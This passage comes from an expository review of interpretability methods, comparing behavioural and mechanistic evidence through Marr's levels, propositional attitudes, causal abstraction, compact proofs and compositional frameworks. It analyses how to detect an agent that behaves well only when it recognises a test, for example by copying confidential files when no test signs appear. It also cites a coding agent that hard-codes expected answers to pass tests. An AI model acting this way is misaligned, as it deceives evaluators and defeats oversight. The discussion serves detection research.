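| Ku and colleagues | Computational and algorithmic | Implementation | Implementation |
| Holtzman and Tan | Mainly computational, partly algorithmic | Not placed | Mainly implementation, partly algorithmic |
| He and colleagues | Computational | Algorithmic | Implementation |
| Davies and Khakzar | Not placed | Algorithmic | Algorithmic |

The circuit for choosing between two names shows why there is disagreement over whether "circuits" belong at the level of algorithm or implementation. "The model discards repeated names" describes an algorithm, and "four heads turn the name movers away from John" describes an implementation. Both descriptions come from the same experiments on the same 26 heads, so there is no correct answer. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between the two levels.

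He and colleagues suggest a better use of the levels, in which each study states the level of its main claim. "This model can complete sentences grammatically" is a computational claim. "It finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and matches the verb" is an algorithmic claim. "These neurons encode whether the subject is singular or plural" is a claim about implementation. This sorts claims instead of techniques, which removes most of the disagreement in the table.

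Marr's levels don't provide a test of whether a claim at one level fits a claim at another. Davies and Khakzar point out that it is trivial to apply Marr's scheme to a trained network by calling its activations the representations and its whole calculation the algorithm. To say anything more informative, a researcher has to interpret particular activations as standing for particular things, and needs terms for those things.

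### Beliefs, desires and intentions

People usually explain one another's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to a proposition. A person can believe that it will rain, want it to rain, or suppose for the sake of argument that it will rain. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) argues that researchers should try to explain AI systems in these terms too, or in refined versions of them.

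He argues that a list of active features leaves out what matters most. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the complete proposition isn't enough either, because a model that represents a war breaking out may believe that one has begun or may have war as a goal, and a safety team would want to know which.

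Chalmers distinguishes between occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, and dispositional attitudes, which are usually inactive but can become active. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, but only dispositionally. In a neural network, occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. A monitor that reads activations could therefore miss a goal that the current input hasn't activated.

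Chalmers challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system, which would list an AI system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A complete log is probably impossible, because anything that believes one proposition arguably believes endless trivial consequences of it, so Chalmers suggests recording only occurrent attitudes or only the most significant ones. He also imagines a version that records the internal mechanism behind each attitude. That version would describe both behaviour and mechanism, with the attitudes connecting the two.

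Building such a log would require knowing which internal states count as which attitudes. Chalmers finds two main principles in philosophical theories of mental content. Under the information principle, a state represents something if it reliably occurs when that thing is present. Under the use principle, a state represents something if it leads to behaviour that suits that thing. Probes test for information and interventions test for use, so these theories fit researchers' existing tools.

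The best example of evidence from both behaviour and mechanism is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its input was only lists of moves, but probes could read from its activations which squares held which pieces. When Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probes' output showed a different piece on a square, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Chalmers thinks this makes a fairly strong case that the network had something like a belief about the position.

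Othello is an unusually convenient subject, though, because the researchers always knew the true board position and could use it to train their probes. They could rarely label claims about the wider world this reliably, and nobody has a set of examples labelled with a model's actual goals. No current method comes close to producing a thought log. Probes find only what someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid that problem but mostly find concepts instead of whole propositions. A chain of thought already consists of propositions, sometimes including goals, but it can leave out important steps or misstate the reasons for an answer.

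Chalmers responds to the common doubt that AI systems have beliefs by saying that researchers can define "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind. A thermostat, for example, has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature in this sense. This avoids the argument about minds, but finding such an attitude also proves less. He accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict behaviour better. He thinks attitudes are still useful because they are easier for people to understand, give reasons for an action, and cover many cases that look different at the level of the algorithm.

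*Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) argues that looking inside a model is necessary to find its attitudes, even though we normally infer other people's attitudes from what they do. The paper criticises a 2023 study in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychology and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child passes such a test, psychologists can assume that the child's brain works much like an adult's, but they cannot assume this about a language model.

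Grzankowski adds that behaviour can always be mimicked. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks each one up. It would talk perfectly without understanding anything. For Grzankowski, intelligence requires internal states that the system uses because of what they represent. He thinks the Othello network may have such states, but the GPT-2 circuit shows a "dumb process". The model gives the answer a competent speaker would give, but it does so by discarding repeated names, with no sign that it uses the meaning of "give".

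Grzankowski also imagines two models that decide on mortgages and never approve Hispanic American applicants. One relies on an odd, financially irrelevant property that happens to coincide perfectly with being Hispanic American. The other represents applicants' ethnicity and uses it. Both should be shut down, but he thinks only the second implements racism.

These examples show that a record of outputs isn't enough. This is a weaker claim than saying that behavioural experiments aren't enough. An experimenter could invent applicants who have the odd property without being Hispanic American, or the reverse, and the two mortgage models would then give different answers. Similarly, GPT-2's outputs on sentences in which both names appeared twice were enough to expose its reliance on repetition. Block's machine is the only example that no such experiment would expose, and nobody could build it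 because there are far too many possible conversations. So Grzankowski is right that behaviour doesn't settle the matter in principle. In practice, the advantage of looking inside a model is that experimenters learn which cases to try, as they did with GPT-2.

### Behaviour first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think researchers use the wrong starting point when they look for attitudes inside models. Researchers typically list the features that define an attitude, find an internal state with most of them, and conclude that the model has the attitude. Herrmann and Levinstein's list for belief, for example, requires a state to be generally accurate, cohere with other states of its kind, work the same way across topics, and guide what the model does.

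The usual evidence comes from probes trained to tell true statements, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", from false ones. Early probes failed on negated sentences, so they had not detected truth in general. Later work found directions that carry over to new topics and kinds of statement. Friedman and Duede accept that this solves much of the problem, but their main objection would apply even to a probe that worked perfectly.

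The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes believing a claim from accepting it. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. For example, a driver who doesn't know whether a roadside box contains a speed camera might slow down anyway, because a fine would be expensive. The driver has accepted that the box contains a camera without believing it.

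Acceptance has most of the features listed for belief. It guides action, it can concern any subject, and the claims a person accepts have to fit together reasonably well. An internal state that meets the requirements could therefore be either belief or acceptance. The difference is that beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas what someone accepts depends on what is at stake. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones, with the evidence and the stakes held fixed, cannot distinguish the two.

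Cherep and colleagues provide a general way of stating this problem. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be two agents' policies, which determine what each does in any situation. Let $M$ be a score and $\phi$ the property that a researcher cares about. The score fails to identify the property if there are two agents for which

$$M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B) \quad \text{but} \quad \phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B)$$

One of their examples is a pair of coding agents that both make a program pass its tests, one by fixing the bug and the other by hard-coding the expected answers. The test score is $M$ and the agent's strategy is $\phi$. A behavioural test is another measurement, taken from the agents' actions, that differs whenever $\phi$ differs. In Friedman and Duede's objection, $M$ is the accuracy of the truth probe and $\phi$ is whether the model believes a statement or merely accepts it.

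Friedman and Duede find the same weakness in research on intentions. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, a word it doesn't end up using can still influence the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams treats this as evidence that the model doesn't really intend to use the word it settles on, since intending something involves committing to it. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan while keeping another available. The internal finding fits both interpretations, so they would look at the model's wider behaviour to decide between them.

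They support their case with a parallel from neuroscience. In 2017, Krakauer and colleagues argued that new tools for recording and controlling neurons had led their field to neglect behaviour. One example was a family of fish that sense their surroundings through a weak electric field. When two of these fish meet, each adjusts its field to avoid jamming the other's. Scientists mapped this response by applying electrical signals across the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that such wide signals mainly serve communication, while prey produce narrow ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that they would never have found with wide ones.

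The example supports a weaker claim than "behaviour first" might suggest. The scientists learned which signals to use by observing the hunt, but they still had to study the nervous system to find the filter. Krakauer and colleagues themselves called for an approach that "unavoidably spans two levels".

Friedman and Duede propose "ecologically sensitive behavioral analysis", which means studying what a model does while systematically varying its circumstances. They treat a language model's environment as a conversation and identify four things to vary: the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can draw on. They count what the model writes and which tools it chooses as its behaviour. They also want severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false.

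As an example, they cite a study in which Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on questions such as banning single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. The models then debated the subject, faced attempts at persuasion, or read about it. When asked again, they often gave different views and changed their choices to match. This finding is useful to anyone who runs a model through long conversations, and it required no access to the model's internals.

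However, the study doesn't separate belief from acceptance any better than a probe does. A model might change its answer because it found the arguments convincing, or because it now takes the other side for granted for the rest of the conversation. To tell these apart, the study would have had to vary the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed. Friedman and Duede partly concede this when they say the results can be stated without mentioning belief.

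### Whether the objection rules out internal evidence

Distinguishing belief from acceptance requires varying the context, which researchers can do as easily while reading activations as while reading outputs. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to delete some original files, and researchers want to know whether it believes that a backup has finished. Let $r(e, s)$ be a probe's reading of how strongly the model represents "the backup has finished" as true, where $e$ is the evidence in the prompt, such as a log entry, and $s$ is the stakes, such as whether the files are test data or a hospital's only patient records. If the model believes the claim, $r$ should change with $e$ and stay much the same as $s$ changes. If it merely accepts the claim, $r$ should change with $s$ even when $e$ doesn't.

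Internal evidence might distinguish belief from acceptance better than behaviour does. An agent that is fairly sure the backup has finished will sensibly delete test data but hesitate to delete patient records, because a mistake would do more harm. Its behaviour changes with the stakes although its belief doesn't, so it looks just like an agent that had only accepted the claim. Asking the agent how confident it is would help, but its answer could also change with the stakes. A probe could show whether the agent's internal representation of the claim had changed.

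The researchers running the experiment would have to check the probe against known truths in the high-stakes prompts too, because a probe that works on ordinary statements can fail on new kinds of sentence, as the early truth probes did on negations. They would also have to change the representation and see whether the agent's decision changes accordingly, in case the probe had picked up information that the model doesn't use. Someone would also have to study behaviour to establish what counts as high stakes for a language model.

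So the objection applies equally to internal and behavioural evidence gathered in too few contexts. Friedman and Duede's wording mostly fits this reading. They say that existing probes are too coarse to draw the distinction and that designing a suitable dataset would be "a research task in itself". They also say that they don't want mechanistic research to stop, but that it isn't the largest part of the story.

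Some philosophers define desire as a cluster of tendencies, such as acting to bring something about, paying attention to information about it, and taking pleasure in it. Friedman and Duede suspect that even perfect access to a model's internals might be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding such a cluster, because one has to see how the model responds as its environment changes. If a desire is a pattern of responses, no single internal state can be the desire. But internal states could still explain why the pattern holds and help predict whether it will continue in untested situations.

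A purely behavioural approach is weakest at predicting such situations. Friedman and Duede accept that findings in one context may not hold in another, and they regard the resulting caution as an advantage. It may be one for scientists, but a developer about to release a model has to make some judgement about contexts the tests didn't cover, and caution alone isn't enough to make it.

Cherep and colleagues, who also want more behavioural testing, see it as a complement to mechanistic analysis. In their view, mechanistic analysis can support strong causal claims about what happens inside a system, but these claims are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across environments. Behavioural tests could identify a pattern, and mechanistic work could then explain how the model produces it. The researchers compare this arrangement to Marr's levels. In one behavioural study of their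 own, they intercepted web pages before shopping agents saw them and altered prices, ratings and other details, so that they could attribute the agents' choices to particular changes. The agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to every kind of change.

### "The model knew it was being tested"

A researcher who uses Marr's levels would break this sentence into separate claims that don't use the word "knew", much as He and colleagues do for deception. At the computational level, the claim is that the agent's treatment of the confidential files depends on whether it is in a test, perhaps because its training rewarded good conduct in situations that looked like tests. Researchers would check this by comparing situations that offer the same files and differ only in signs of testing, such as obviously invented company names. At the algorithmic level, the claim is that the model combines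 these signs into a single representation of being in a test and uses it to decide what to do. If so, very different signs should have the same effect, and changing that one representation should remove the effect of all of them. At the implementation level, researchers would have to find the features and heads involved and intervene on them.

For Chalmers, saying that a model "knows" it is being tested makes specific claims about its internal state. The state's content must be "this is a test", and the model must judge this to be true. A feature that is active whenever the text mentions testing would show neither, since the model could be considering the possibility and rejecting it. The judgement must also be occurrent, meaning that the model is making it at the time. A model trained on descriptions of safety tests may know dispositionally that such tests exist, and could say so if asked,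 without this affecting what it does. Finally, knowledge requires more than a true belief. If the same state were just as active when the model worked for real customers, the model would be treating everything as a test and would be right this time only by luck. Researchers would therefore need readings from real use as well as from tests, and interventions to show that the state affected the model's decision.

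Friedman and Duede's approach would add a possibility that is easy to miss with the other two vocabularies. The model might act as if someone were testing it whenever the stakes are high, just as the driver slows down for a box that may be empty. That would be acceptance, and it would need a different remedy, because removing the signs of testing would do little to change the behaviour of a model that is merely being careful. Researchers would distinguish caution from knowledge by varying the signs of testing and the stakes independently, across different tools and conversation lengths. Observing a single refusal to copy the files is not a severe test, because a model that never copies confidential files would also refuse.

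The behavioural approach has particular difficulty with this sentence, however, because every experiment on the model is itself a test. Friedman and Duede mention that models may change their behaviour when they detect observation. If a model detected observation in every version of the experiment, its behaviour would never vary, so the researchers would see nothing unusual. They could compare the experiments with records of real use, but real use rarely involves the same incentives to misbehave. An internal reading that had proved reliable elsewhere could show that the model represented even the most realistic version as a test.

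Without evidence of that kind, if matched experiments show it, the developer can still write that the agent leaves confidential files alone when there are signs of testing and copies them when there are none. This description attributes no knowledge to the model, but it is enough reason to distrust the test.

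## Mapping a circuit onto a behaviour-level model

Causal abstraction can give a precise meaning to the claim that an agent combines every sign of a safety test into one internal representation. A researcher matches each variable in a simple model of the behaviour to a part of the network, then checks whether changing the variable has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose the framework as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability as a whole. They point out that anyone with a network's weights can calculate every activation, so a complete causal account already exists, but people can't follow it. They therefore ask when a simpler algorithm is a faithful description of the network and not just a plausible story.

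### The equality task by hand

Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The input is two pairs of objects. The right answer is 1 if both pairs match or neither does, and 0 if only one pair matches. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate steps:

$$V_1 = [a=b], \qquad V_2 = [c=d], \qquad \text{output} = [V_1 = V_2]$$

A statement in square brackets has the value 1 if true and 0 if false. This algorithm is the high-level model. Saying that a system implements it is a stronger claim than saying that the system gives the right answers, because a system could give the same answers without comparing the pairs separately.

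Suppose the base input is $(a,a,c,d)$, where different letters stand for different objects. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so $V_1 = 1$, $V_2 = 0$ and the output is 0. Suppose the source input is $(e,f,g,g)$, for which $V_1 = 0$. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the base input but gives $V_1$ the value it has on the source input. Both variables are then 0, so the output becomes 1. That would be the wrong answer for $(a,a,c,d)$, but the algorithm must output it if $V_1$ plays its assigned role.

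To try the same swap on a network, the researcher needs an alignment, which assigns each high-level variable its own group of numbers inside the network and a rule for translating those numbers into a value of the variable. The alignment can leave out numbers that have no counterpart in the algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a network small enough to check by hand. It takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and its first layer computes

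$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3)$$

The alignment matches $V_1$ to the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ and reads it as 1 when the two numbers are equal. It matches $V_2$ to $(h_3, h_4)$ in the same way. Writing $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_3 + h_4$, the rest of the network computes

$$y = \max\big(0,\ |p - q| - 0.99(p + q)\big)$$

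and its answer is 1 if $y = 0$ and 0 otherwise. (A larger network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand follows the same formula.)

Let the base input be $(0,0,0,1)$ and the source input $(1,0,1,1)$. On the base input, $p = 0$ and $q = 1$, so $y = 0.01$ and the answer is 0. On the source input, $(h_1, h_2) = (1, 0)$. Copying these values into the base run gives $p = 1$ and $q = 1$. The expression inside the maximum is now $-1.98$, so $y = 0$ and the answer is 1. The algorithm gave the same answer after the corresponding swap.

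This match holds for inputs of 0 and 1 but not for all numbers. If the first pair differed by 1 and the second by 300, $y$ would be 1.01 and the network would answer 0, although neither pair matches. A claim that a network implements an algorithm therefore needs a stated range of inputs, just as a claim about behaviour does.

In general, the requirement is that

$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \text{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

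for every intervention $i$ that the alignment covers. Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, $\omega(i)$ is the intervention on the algorithm that corresponds to $i$, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into the algorithm's. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening on the algorithm. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes, this equation alone doesn't say where the network represents each variable. The alignment's separate groups supply that information.

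### From one swap to a score

Interchange interventions only use values that the network produces on some real input, so there is no need to decide what an activation that never occurs would mean. This also keeps the number of tests finite when the inputs are finite. The larger hand-built network, which compares three shapes, has 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 ways to choose a base and one source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources. Geiger and colleagues' code confirms that the network and the algorithm agree in all of these cases.

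Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{interventions with matching outputs}}{\text{interventions tried}}$$

Suppose a researcher swaps $V_1$ in 1,000 pairs of inputs and the network's output matches the algorithm's in 930 of them, for a score of 0.93. Suppose also that the base and the source already had the same value of $V_1$ in 500 of the pairs. The swap shouldn't change the output in those pairs, so an accurate network would match the algorithm on them even if the researcher had swapped a part that does nothing. The 0.93 should therefore be compared with 0.50 rather than zero. If the network matched on all 500 of those pairs, it matched on 430 of the other 500, or 0.86.

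When each input is its own source, this score measures ordinary agreement between outputs, so input–output accuracy is a special case of it. An average can hide rare failures. Geiger and colleagues let researchers choose which interventions to count, how to measure disagreement and how to summarise it. They suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful account for some kinds of input and only a looser one for others.

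Finding the alignment is much harder in a trained network, because each neuron tends to carry parts of several variables. When Geiger and his co-authors trained a network on the equality task, they couldn't find groups of neurons that matched the algorithm. They found a match after rotating the activations, which is like describing the same points on a map with tilted axes.

Their method, distributed alignment search, learns this rotation. It rotates the activations from the base and source runs, swaps the coordinates assigned to one variable, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish its calculation. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The researcher then measures how often they match on new pairs of inputs. This is an important safeguard because the rotation was trained to produce the match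 the researcher hopes to find.

### One definition for several methods

Geiger and colleagues show that many existing methods amount to testing different high-level models. LIME, a popular method for explaining a single output, is one of the simplest cases. It fits a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to the network's outputs on inputs close to the original one, and scores the fit by the average difference between the two models' outputs on those inputs. LIME doesn't match any of the simple model's internal steps to parts of the network, so the causal model it tests has only two variables, the input and the output.

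| Method | High-level model | What a match establishes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Input and output | The simple model gives similar outputs near one input |
| Mediation analysis | Input, a chosen set of activations, and output | The effect of a change in the input passes through those activations |
| Circuit analysis | Input, output, and a switch that cuts every connection outside the circuit | The behaviour survives when the switch is on |
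| Full causal abstraction | Input, output, and each step of a proposed algorithm | Changing any step has the effect the algorithm implies |

Causal abstraction treats feeding a network a different input as an intervention, just like changing its activations, so claims about inputs and claims about activations have the same formal status. Behaviour-level and mechanistic explanations therefore differ in how many internal variables they include, and a researcher can add these variables one at a time. This makes causal abstraction the strongest candidate for a formal account relating the two levels.

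The table also shows that some successful tests establish little. GPT-2's name-choosing circuit did well on its faithfulness test, but that doesn't show that the circuit discards repeated names. Testing that would require defining a variable such as "which name appeared twice" and swapping its value between sentences. The experiments that altered position information came closer to this. Similarly, ablating a concept can show that a network uses it, but not how.

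Steering is harder to fit into the framework. If swapping a variable works, the researcher can use it to control the network, but controlling the network through a variable doesn't show that the network itself uses that variable. Geiger and colleagues imagine an activation that has the same value on every input. Swapping it between inputs does nothing, so it can't carry information about them, yet adding a direction to it might still change the output. They conclude that steering alone doesn't show how a network reasons.

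For the coding errors caused by misleading comments, a researcher would find the part of the network matched to "the answer the comment implies" and copy its activations from one snippet into another with a different comment and different code. In cases where the model normally follows the comment rather than the code, its wrong answer should change to the one implied by the first snippet's comment.

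### How any algorithm can fit any network

A rotation is a fairly simple way to translate activations, but nothing in the definition requires simplicity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any reversible map, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
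- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that the first four are reasonable for large networks, though the second and third can fail. The second guarantees that an activation identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can assign the activation whatever values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. The third means that after any swap, the map can translate the new values back into an activation that leads to the required output, so in principle the map can carry out the whole algorithm itself.

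Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small circuit for the equality task that stores two values. The first is $V_1 = [a=b]$, and the second is the final answer, $W$, which it calculates from all four inputs in one step. The circuit outputs $W$ and never uses $V_1$.

We can define $V_2 = [V_1 = W]$, which equals $W$ when $V_1$ is 1 and the opposite of $W$ when $V_1$ is 0. In both cases, $V_2$ indicates whether the second pair matches. The pair $(V_1, W)$ can therefore be translated into $(V_1, V_2)$ and back without losing information.

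On the base input $(a,a,c,d)$, the circuit has $V_1 = 1$ and $W = 0$, so $V_2 = 0$. Suppose we swap in $V_1 = 0$ and hold $V_2$ at 0. When we translate this back to the circuit, $W$ must differ from $V_1$, so $W$ becomes 1 and the circuit outputs 1, as the algorithm does. Changing $V_1$ alone would have no effect on this circuit, but every such swap will succeed because the translation sets $W$ directly to the new answer.

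Sutter and colleagues tested whether researchers could find such maps in practice. They compared maps that used groups of neurons as they were, maps that rotated the activations, and non-linear maps that were themselves reversible neural networks. They first trained a three-layer network on a version of the equality task with longer inputs. With rotations, the scores for the two-comparison algorithm fell sharply at the third layer, which would suggest that the comparisons were no longer accessible there. With non-linear maps, the scores were close to perfect at every layer, which removed this apparent evidence that the comparisons were inaccessible at the third layer.

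They then applied the most complex non-linear map to an untrained network with random weights and still reached over 80%. This result goes further than the theorem, which only covers networks that solve the task.

The team also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task of choosing between two names. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the non-linear map matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

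It is implausible that an untrained model chooses names by this algorithm, so a high score alone doesn't show whether the model or the map has learned it. Researchers had already faced this problem with probes, since a powerful enough probe can itself learn a property.

### What would make a match informative

The simplest response is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, and in the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score and the model's own accuracy rose roughly together. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly allows only linear maps that cannot magnify an activation. The paper also notes that several alignments may exist between the same two models, so restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

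Restricting the maps to linear ones requires researchers to assume in advance how networks store information. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store each symbol's identity in the direction of the activation and its position in the activation's size, which a linear map can't separate. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly. That gives some support to the restriction, but most searches have used linear maps, which would miss such a variable. Simple maps may miss real structure, while powerful ones find structure everywhere, a problem Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may partly learn the task themselves.

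Testing whether the match generalises is a better response, because it doesn't require a theory of how networks store information. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored poorly. The map had learned something about particular names, not a general way to read their order. But in their main experiments the maps did generalise to new examples of the same kind, including in untrained networks. An ordinary held-out set is therefore too easy a test, and the new inputs need to differ from the training inputs in some way that should be irrelevant to the algorithm.

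Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion and agree that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some reversible map can match to it. Hilary Putnam and John Searle made similar arguments about physical systems and computer programs long before. Geiger, Harding and Icard think such a match provides everything a causal explanation could if the aim is only to control one system on a fixed set of inputs. But people almost always want to know what a system will do on inputs they haven't tried, and a contrived match is little help with that.

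Their example is a child who solves the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair, they should also solve the task with arrows, provided they can tell up from down. A child who fails was using something narrower than sameness. Researchers can test a network the same way, by finding the alignment using shapes and faces and then checking whether it predicts what the network does with arrows. The odd circuit with $V_1$ and $W$ would give no reason to expect success, since it calculates the whole answer in one step and has no separate comparison to reuse.

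Under this reply, causal abstraction is still a valid method, but a high score is not enough on its own. Researchers can strengthen the evidence further by applying the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the trained network scores 0.93 and the untrained one 0.85, most of the trained network's score comes from the map.

These checks also matter for monitoring, because an alignment includes a rule for reading a variable from activations and so could serve as a detector for a variable such as "this is a test". But if that rule is powerful enough to compute the answer itself, the detector may go off when a clever reader would recognise the situation as a test, whether or not the model has recognised it.

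### Scoring an explanation by what it proves

Compact proofs connect mechanism to behaviour in a different way. Instead of checking that the parts of an explanation match the parts of a network, a researcher uses the explanation to prove something about the network's outputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove statements of the form

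$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(l, M(t))\big] \geq b$$

This means the model $M$ scores at least $b$ on average over inputs $t$ with correct answers $l$. Gross and colleagues use accuracy as the score $f$ in their experiments. A good explanation should allow a bound close to the model's true accuracy and a proof short enough to be practical. They estimate a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to calculate the bound.

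Gross and colleagues trained 151 small networks, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of one in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

One can prove how accurate such a network is without knowing any of this, by running it on all 16,777,216 possible inputs. The table below gives the average results for this method and for two proofs that use the explanation.

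| Proof | Use of the mechanism | Proven accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 99.92% | About $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic | Treats attention, copying and the direct path from input to output separately | 95.31% | About $2^{25}$ |
| Sub-cubic | Also uses the pattern in what the head attends to and copies | 70.2% | About $2^{21}$ |

The brute-force proof is a behavioural test that covers every input. Knowing how the network divides up its work cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and weakens the proven bound by less than five percentage points. This is an unusually direct measure of what looking inside a model adds. Nobody could try every input to a language model, so only the shorter kinds of proof would be possible.

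A proof must assume that the parts of the network left out of the explanation do as much damage as they can, whereas the experiments on GPT-2's name-choosing circuit replaced those parts with average values. A false or contrived explanation therefore can't produce a false guarantee, but the guarantee will be weak or take a lot of computation to prove. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for scoring explanations that researchers have found by other means, both for this reason and because it measures accuracy and simplicity.

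The same strictness makes the method hard to extend. Even these tiny networks contain small irregularities that look like noise. Their effects may largely cancel out, but unless the researcher can show this, the proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way, and that worst case grows as more components interact. Gross and colleagues identify this as the key challenge. A weak bound can also result more from a weak proof than from a poor explanation. Without one mathematical refinement, for example, the sub-cubic proof's bound fell from 70.2% to 34.9% with about the same amount of computation.

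A compact proof can guarantee how often a model is right, but unlike causal abstraction, it doesn't test whether each named step has the effect that the explanation gives it. The proof also requires a definition of the behaviour that is precise enough to score, which is easy to write for "outputs the largest number" and hard for "doesn't deceive the user".

### Requiring the parts to add up

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* uses category theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with how things combine. It describes a model in two ways. The syntax is a diagram of the model's parts and the connections between them. The semantics specifies the function that each part computes. An interpretation assigns explanations that a person can understand to the parts of the diagram, and also to the functions. The two must agree:

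$$I_S = I_C \circ [\![\,\cdot\,]\!]$$

Here $I_S$ explains a part from its place in the diagram, $[\![\,\cdot\,]\!]$ gives the function the part computes, and $I_C$ explains that function. For the equality task, a researcher might label one box in the diagram "compares the second pair". The label is acceptable only if someone examining the box's function would describe it the same way. The box that calculates $W$ in the odd circuit would fail this test because it computes the whole answer.

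Labels alone aren't enough, because "a mathematical function" would be a correct description of every box. The framework therefore also requires each explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct the part's function within a chosen margin of error. If every part passes, combining the explanations recovers the behaviour of the whole. Among the explanations that pass, the best is the shortest. The total cost of describing the model's behaviour is

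$$L(\text{behaviour}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{explanation})$$

where $L$ is a length in bits. The last term is the information needed to correct whatever the explanation gets wrong. A researcher sets a limit on these errors and then makes the explanation as short as possible.

Penalising long explanations could help with Sutter and colleagues' objection. If an explanation had to include the map that connects it to the network, an eight-layer non-linear map would make it very long, so a rotation would usually be preferred. Causal abstraction has no such penalty. But the length of an explanation depends on the language and on what the reader already knows, so the framework minimises a measurable upper limit on it instead.

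The framework also lets researchers reorganise a model's diagram into simpler parts, as long as the model's behaviour stays the same. This is useful when one neuron has several functions, but it seems to bring back part of the problem. The odd circuit and the two-comparison algorithm behave identically, so a reorganisation could turn one into the other, and the resulting explanation would describe a circuit the model doesn't have. The framework permits checking each part on interventions as well as ordinary inputs, which would help to prevent this.

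The two formalisms use different terms but have much in common. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that many existing definitions of causal abstraction are special cases of one category-theoretic definition. A researcher could therefore use interchange interventions to test whether the parts have the right effects, and description length to choose between the alignments that pass this test.

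## Checking whether another mechanism would explain the same behaviour

Choosing the shorter of two explanations matters only if both pass the tests, which often happens. Several mechanisms may give the same outputs on every input anyone has tried, and several accounts of one network may fit everything researchers measured inside it. A developer who has found one good explanation therefore has to look for others before relying on it.

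### Different mechanisms, same test results

One common cause is shortcut learning, in which a network learns a cue that accompanied the right answer during training instead of what its developers wanted it to learn. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. An agent has to cross a grid of 100 tiles, some of them lava, to reach a goal. Blue guardrails surround the safe bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One agent avoids lava with or without guardrails. Another has only learned to follow guardrails and fails without them. A third avoids lava when it sees guardrails and cuts across it when it doesn't. All three pass every test. Removing the guardrails from a few layouts would expose the second and third agents, but only a tester who already suspected the guardrails would think to do this.

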